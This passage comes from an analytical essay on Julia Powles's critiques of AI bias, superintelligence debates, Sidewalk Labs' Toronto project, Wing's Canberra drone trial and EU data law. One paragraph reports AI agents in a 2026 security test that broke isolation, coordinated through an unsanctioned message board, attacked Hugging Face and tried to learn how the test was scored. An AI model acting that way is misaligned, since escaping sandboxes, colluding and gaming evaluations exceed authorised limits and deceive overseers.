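The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff has since made a more detailed version of the argument. In *The Ethics of AI* (2025), he discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for more than 7,000 people in Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated 45% of Black people as high risk, compared with 23% of white people. Mühlhoff calls this uneven spread of errors second-degree bias. Even if the program made no errors, it would still rate Black defendants as riskier, because poverty, schooling and past discrimination affect who reoffends. Mühlhoff calls this first-degree bias and considers it reason enough to abolish the system.

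Mühlhoff adds that engineers cannot easily correct even the errors. A court learns of its mistake when someone it released reoffends, but it usually never finds out that someone it imprisoned would have stayed out of trouble, so engineers cannot use the cases that hurt defendants most to improve the program. He goes too far in calling such mistakes "difficult to impossible" to detect, because ProPublica detected some in calculating its 45%, though only by following people who had high scores but were free. He is right that the information is missing because of how courts operate, which adjusting the software cannot fix.

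In the book's conclusion, *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI*, Mühlhoff (2025) warns that fairness studies "backfire as bug-fixing services to the industry" unless they also confront profit and data extraction. This condition makes his criticism easier to defend than the 2018 essay's, because it allows for research like *Gender Shades* when people use it to challenge a company or a police force.

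### The technical work Powles supports

Powles and three researchers from Australia's national science agency wrote the machine learning conference paper *Position: We Need Responsible, Application-Driven (RAD) AI Research* (Hartman, Ong et al., 2025). They propose that researchers start from a particular use, such as farming or broadcasting, and work with the people it will affect.

Their method has three stages. Researchers first assemble a team that includes specialists from the field and community members. They then examine the laws, ethical commitments and hidden assumptions that bear on the problem, and choose measures of success that suit it. Finally, they test the system in steps, watching for hazards as conditions change. The second stage includes the 2018 essay's question of whether AI is the right solution at all, which researchers are supposed to answer before the work begins.

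The 2025 paper endorses work such as building fast approximations of complex agricultural models and aligning language models with existing principles for the use of AI in broadcasting. It also calls for better ways to explain opaque models. One technique makes a model pass through intermediate concepts that a person can check, although extra information can leak between the steps and mislead the checker. In 2018 Powles mentioned explainable AI as one of the "progressive" topics that made some of her computer science colleagues wary. She evidently objected to explanation as a substitute for deciding whether to use a system, because the 2025 paper treats explanation as useful once that decision has been made.

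Hartman and colleagues also criticise the term "responsible AI" for failing to specify who is responsible, for what and to whom. They reject checklists as too simple, and they compare AI with food and medicines, which companies must test before and after sale. The proposal is sensible but untried, since they do not follow any project through all three stages. They also do not explain what happens if the community says no and the company or agency paying for the work wants to continue.

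### The argument about superintelligence

In the 2018 talk, Powles spent much less time on superintelligence than on bias. She was frustrated that people who discussed superintelligence ignored the companies involved in the conversation and the participants who would like to live forever. She also said the topic already received "more than enough conversation" from people who had the luxury to worry about it.

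These are reasons to distrust the discussion, but they don't show whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous. Many safety researchers also deny that they ignore companies. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on governments to hold the developers of the most advanced AI legally accountable for harms they could foresee and prevent. They also disagreed with Powles about how much attention the subject gets, estimating that only 1% to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. The two sides may be counting different things, since people can discuss a subject a lot without researching it much.

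Powles's view also depended on what AI could do in 2018. She described its main uses as "rather crude" sorting and matching, and asked computer scientists whether AI was just "sexed-up statistics". Senior lawyers and judges had told her that their profession was doomed because DeepMind's AlphaGo program had beaten the world's leading player at the board game Go. She called this an extraordinary jump, and she was right, given the evidence they offered.

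Hartman and colleagues take the subject more seriously in their 2025 paper, where they discuss artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks) as a rival to their own approach. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which Bengio led, to argue that even existing models carry risks that the best safeguards have not overcome. They worry that very large models develop abilities nobody foresaw, and that a defect in one model spreads to every product built on it. They also object to advancing AI through computing power alone, without regard to social or ethical limits. These are arguments about how the technology works, and safety researchers make several of them too.

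In 2018 Powles described AI systems as "running a loop on the past and calling it the future". That description still fits a program like COMPAS, but it no longer fits the most capable AI. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The models had learned from existing mathematics, but it did not contain the proof.

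The behaviour of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, more directly challenges the idea that loss of control is a distant worry. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

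These agents were not superintelligent, and OpenAI built them and ran the test, which supports Powles's demand that people discuss the companies involved. But the incident makes safety research much harder to dismiss as a luxury. The 2025 paper came out before the attack, and Powles's July 2026 remarks about ChatGPT in schools concerned ordinary safeguards, so neither shows whether she would still call the subject a diversion.

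## Google in Toronto, delivery drones and the rules Powles proposes

Powles has also studied how companies in the Google group move into public space, first on Toronto's waterfront and then in the sky over Canberra. In both places, she found that public officials were so keen to attract an innovative company that they let it set many of the terms. The rules she has proposed since 2017 would give people and governments more control over such companies.

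### The plan for Toronto's waterfront

Quayside is a 12-acre former industrial site about a mile from the centre of Toronto. Its main owner is Waterfront Toronto, a development corporation founded in 2001 by the national, provincial and city governments. In March 2017 Waterfront Toronto invited bids to plan a new district there, and in October it chose Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

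Sidewalk Labs proposed timber towers, self-driving vehicles and a "digital layer" of sensors and software across the district. The city would no longer zone land for homes or factories. An owner could use a building for almost anything as long as sensors showed that noise, smoke and traffic stayed below set limits. Each household would pay for what it threw away, which the rubbish chutes would measure.

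Goodman and Powles (2019), in *Urbanism Under Google*, examined the project's first eighteen months, before the company released its full plan. Waterfront Toronto's board had only days to consider the first agreement, because the prime minister, the provincial premier and the mayor were already scheduled to announce it. The public got a four-page summary. The full 29-page agreement came out nine and a half months later, on the day a new one replaced it. Nobody could force an earlier release, because freedom of information law does not cover Waterfront Toronto.

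The secrecy mattered because the full text showed that the deal was exclusive, although the invitation to bidders had said it would not be. Both agreements barred Waterfront Toronto from considering other developments anywhere on the 880-acre eastern waterfront while they lasted. City councillors had read in an official report that the plan concerned 12 acres. In February 2019, journalists revealed that Sidewalk Labs was offering to finance a light railway in return for a share of property taxes, developers' fees and the rise in land values across the area. Governments were already spending C$1.25 billion on flood protection that would make much of this land fit to build on, while Sidewalk Labs had committed about $50 million.

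The company also invented a category called "Urban Data" for anything sensors collected in the district, including in rented flats whose tenants did not control the devices. An independent trust would decide who could use the data, and by default anyone could use it for free once names and other identifying details were removed. Ann Cavoukian, a former Ontario privacy commissioner who was advising the company, resigned within four days. She said the company had broken a promise to remove those details at the moment of collection.

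Goodman and Powles objected that the trust set no limit on how much data companies could collect and created no areas free of surveillance. In their view, the proposal drew people into discussing who should manage the data before anyone had decided whether to collect it. Powles makes the same complaint about work on AI bias. Free access for everyone is hard to reconcile with their charge that Sidewalk Labs would monopolise the data, but they answered that a company with Google's strength in analysis would still gain the most from the data.

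Goodman and Powles were most concerned about who would run the digital layer. To enforce parking rules, for example, the city might have to get its data through Sidewalk Labs' software, on the same terms as any outside app developer. The company could then change those terms or favour its own services. Much of this is conjecture based on a vision document that didn't make clear who would own the system, although Goodman and Powles reasonably treated that vagueness as a fault in itself.

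They cited Google Fiber, the group's broadband business, as a precedent. In Louisville, Kentucky, it laid cables in very shallow trenches, withdrew in 2019 and paid the city $3.84 million to repair the streets. This is good evidence that a city can be left with the costs of a company's experiment, but weaker evidence of lasting domination, because the company left.

Goodman and Powles thought, above all, that no single company should have the central role in planning a district. They did not oppose new technology or private partners, but they wanted the city to run any data trust and approve data collection step by step. They also wanted independent reviews of each service and ordinary competitive purchasing.

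Sidewalk Labs promised large public benefits in its *Master Innovation and Development Plan*, released in June 2019. Under the plan, 40% of homes would cost less than the market rate, and a timber factory would provide about 2,500 person-years of work over 20 years, or 125 full-time jobs at a time. An outside consultancy estimated that the whole scheme would create 44,000 permanent jobs by 2040 and add $14.2 billion a year to Canada's economy, according to VentureBeat's *Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs unveils 1,524-page development plan for Toronto's waterfront*. But those estimates assumed that governments would approve the plan at full scale, which by then meant 190 acres.

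Botero Arcila (2025) accepts part of this case in *How the Law Makes Smart Cities Unaccountable*. Smart-city projects can make services more efficient and produce data that helps local officials learn from their policies, but they also give companies and governments more surveillance power.

### Why the project ended

Waterfront Toronto refused to evaluate the draft until the company dealt with its main objections. The two sides reached a deal on 31 October 2019. The project shrank from 190 acres to 12, according to Waterfront Toronto's *Quayside Public Briefing Handout* (2019), and Sidewalk Labs lost its role as lead property developer. Waterfront Toronto took charge of privacy and data, and the proposed trust was dropped. The company also agreed to let Canadian businesses and governments use its patents worldwide for free, according to The Logic's *Breaking down the deal between Sidewalk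 Labs and Waterfront Toronto*.

This gave Goodman and Powles much of what they had asked for. It also showed they had been too pessimistic, since their article described public criticism as changing almost nothing of substance.

Sidewalk Labs withdrew on 7 May 2020. Its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, said economic uncertainty during the pandemic had made the 12-acre project too hard to finance "without sacrificing core parts of the plan". Less than a week later, Hackett (2020) disputed that explanation in *Sidewalk Labs' Toronto project was dead on arrival*.

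The project faced other pressures. Roth and McIntyre (2020) report in *Breaking down Sidewalk Labs' decision to abandon its Toronto smart-city project* that Doctoroff had complained in November 2019 that 12 acres were too few to meet the project's climate goal. The next month Larry Page, the Google co-founder who had championed the project, stepped down as head of Alphabet. In April 2020 Alphabet reported steep losses in the division that included Sidewalk Labs.

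Campaigners claimed a victory over Silicon Valley, but Bianca Wylie, the project's best-known local critic, was more careful. She granted that the pandemic was part of the cause but thought the official explanation hid years of public involvement (Wylie, 2020, *In Toronto, Google's Attempt to Privatize Government Fails*).

The critics can fairly claim to have helped shrink the project, and Doctoroff said its small size made it harder to carry out. They cannot show that it would have failed without the pandemic, because company staff were still lobbying all three levels of government in mid-April 2020. Goodman and Powles deserve less credit, because residents, journalists, Ontario's auditor general and dissenting board members had done most of the work of opposing the project before their article appeared.

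Google absorbed Sidewalk Labs at the end of 2021. The following year, Waterfront Toronto chose two Canadian developers, Dream Unlimited and Great Gulf, to build on the site.

### Delivery drones in Canberra

Wing, Alphabet's drone company, delivers small orders such as coffee, snacks and medicines. Its first trial in a residential suburb ran from July 2018 to February 2019 in Bonython, in southern Canberra. Only 164 of about 4,000 residents could order anything, but everyone had to live with the flights.

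Zenz and Powles (2024), in *Resisting technological inevitability*, reconstructed the trial from 1,119 pages of government documents that residents had obtained through freedom of information requests. They also used Wing's publicity, evidence to a parliamentary inquiry, and visits to Canberra and to Logan, the Queensland city that became Wing's busiest site. These sources show in unusual detail how officials reasoned, but they are less reliable on what the whole suburb thought, because much of the residents' evidence comes from Bonython Against Drones, the group that organised the opposition.

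Noise was the main complaint, and some people said they left home for long periods to escape it. Others worried about privacy, dropped cargo and the effect on birds. The group collected 1,043 signatures against the trial and reported that 80% of the residents it spoke to were opposed. Wing told the inquiry that only 40% of the feedback it received was negative. Zenz and Powles trust the campaigners' figure more, because volunteers went door to door. But neither figure is a sound measure of opinion, because the volunteers were petitioning against the trial and Wing heard only from people who chose to contact it.

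The regulators left a gap in their oversight of Wing's drone trial. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority exempted Wing from its usual rules against flying near people, over populated areas and out of the operator's sight. It dealt only with safety and referred noise complaints back to the local government. In January 2018 local officials had listed 15 risks and accepted sole responsibility for several, including harm to wildlife. By February 2019 the local government was telling the inquiry that it had little role beyond licensing land for take-off. It relied on Wing's own noise measurements, and it let the trial proceed although its ecologists thought Wing's wildlife research was not enough to justify doing so.

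The inquiry recommended little more than better public information, cooperation with federal agencies and a wildlife study, which had still not appeared when Zenz and Powles wrote. Residents achieved more with the federal infrastructure department, which had assumed that aircraft noise regulations did not apply to drones. The campaigners, who included a retired aviation law expert, persuaded the department that they did.

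Zenz and Powles use "inevitability" to mean the belief that a technology will spread whatever people decide, so that they can only adapt to it. Politicians who believe this have a reason to help the company early, and residents who believe it have a reason to stop objecting. Zenz and Powles concede that nobody said outright that "drones are inevitable", but they infer the belief from claims that cities need drones, that people want them or that they have already arrived. Wing, for instance, wrote that the question was no longer whether drones would be part of the future but how to manage them.

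That example fits the definition well, but Zenz and Powles also count statements that do not. An official who supports drones because they will bring investment is making a testable claim, and may well think the city is free to refuse. Counting such statements as belief in inevitability makes that belief look more common than their documents show.

Zenz and Powles also argue that Bonython's resistance proved the belief false. The resistance did show that a community can change how officials treat a new technology. But two months after the trial ended, Wing began a commercial service in the north of Canberra, which lasted until August 2023. The company said it left because it now wanted to fly from large shopping centres and could not find a suitable one. Zenz and Powles attribute the departure to the backlash, but this is hard to establish because Wing kept flying in Canberra for four more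 years.

Wing says its drones save customers time and money and reduce traffic, emissions and road accidents. These reductions depend on flights replacing car journeys, which nobody measured in Bonython. The local government relied heavily on a 2018 report that Wing had commissioned from the consultancy AlphaBeta. According to Zenz and Powles, the report conflated a food delivery market worth A$0.26 billion over 20 years with a military and industrial one worth A$5.5 billion.

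The service has since grown, mainly in the United States. In January 2026 Wing and the retailer Walmart announced that they would extend it to another 150 stores. In undated slides published by the International Civil Aviation Organization, Wing expects to cover up to 40 million people by the end of the year. That figure includes everyone within delivery range, even people who don't use the service or don't want drones flying overhead. Wing also flies blood samples between two London hospitals. Bonython's campaigners mocked the idea that Canberra needed coffee delivered by air, but they said they were not against drones in general and might have accepted the hospital flights.

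### The right to an explanation

Powles's most detailed legal proposal concerns people whom a computer has turned down, perhaps for a loan. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed about whether this information had to include an explanation of the particular decision.

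Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation did not give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The regulation mentions that right only in its preamble, which is not binding. They thought the binding articles required a company to describe only how its system worked in general. Under that reading, a bank could tell a rejected applicant that it considers income and past debts without saying which of them counted against her.

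Andrew Selbst and Powles replied later that year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person receiving it, who is probably not an engineer. It must at least let her use her other rights, such as the right to contest the decision. The bank's general description would fail this test, because the applicant could not tell from it whether the bank had made a mistake about her.

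The European Court of Justice came close to their reading in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company might satisfy the rule by telling a customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, a method Wachter and Mittelstadt had themselves proposed with Chris Russell. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

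The right therefore exists in European law, but it covers only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. A company may avoid it by giving a human a real part in the decision. The right also helps people challenge a system only one case at a time. A lender can fully explain every refusal and still be using a system that should not exist, so the right is a modest remedy by the standard of Powles's own essay on bias.

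### Fines and corporate fault

In *The Corporate Culpability of Big Tech*, a 2023 chapter in *The Culpable Corporate Mind*, edited by the legal scholar Elise Bant, Powles asked why such large companies face such small liabilities. One difficulty is that many laws require proof that a company acted knowingly or dishonestly. Courts have traditionally looked for a senior person who knew about the wrongdoing. This works for a family firm but much less well for a company whose knowledge is spread across thousands of employees and automated systems. Bant's solution is to infer a company's intentions from the systems it sets up and keeps running. The main objection is that a court could then find a company dishonest when no individual in it was.

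In her 2018 talk, given a week before the GDPR took effect, Powles called data protection fines an operating cost that companies could easily afford. The GDPR raised the maximum fine to 4% of worldwide revenue. She warned that this might make regulators more cautious, because companies would fight harder against larger fines.

Powles was partly right. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, which is more than a trivial operating cost, and Meta appealed. Similarly, in competition law, the European Commission fined Google €1.49 billion in 2019 over its advertising contracts, but a court annulled the fine five years later.

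### Approval, limits on data and public AI

Powles complained in the same talk that books about technology spend nine chapters on problems and then throw "a spitball at a few solutions" in the tenth. Her own proposals were also brief, and she offered them for others to develop.

She observed that nearly everyone who writes about the subject ends up wanting an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to approve systems before they can affect many people's life chances. The EU's AI Act comes closest. It requires companies to assess high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, before selling them. But companies usually do the assessment themselves, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026. The United States has no general approval system for AI, although the Food and Drug Administration reviews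 medical software.

One weakness of the comparison with medicines is that a general AI model is harder to test. A trial can test a drug because the drug treats a stated illness at a stated dose, but people use a model for thousands of purposes, and its developer may update it every few months. Approval is also expensive, so requiring it could keep out smaller rivals and protect the large companies Powles wants to restrain.

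She suggested a levy on the data those companies have accumulated, or a limited period of exclusive use, like the term of a patent. She admitted that the legal tools might not yet exist. European law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than their purpose requires, but it sets no fixed term, and the company chooses the purpose. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires Google to share some search data with competing search engines. Neither the EU nor the United States charges a levy on stored data. A tax authority would struggle to value the data, since the same records can be worth a great deal to one company and almost nothing to another. Ending exclusive use would risk giving more parties access to personal information.

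Powles was most hopeful about publicly funded AI. Public bodies hold many of the long-running datasets that AI needs, and she thought they could buy the computing power if governments had the will. Publicly funded AI needs money more than new laws. In September 2025, Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model trained on a public supercomputer. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and it performed well below the best commercial models.

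Public ownership would also not resolve some of Powles's own concerns. A public model would still use a great deal of electricity, which she said she never heard anyone address. A public body can also misuse records, just as a company can. In the Royal Free case, the hospital trust was the one that broke the law.
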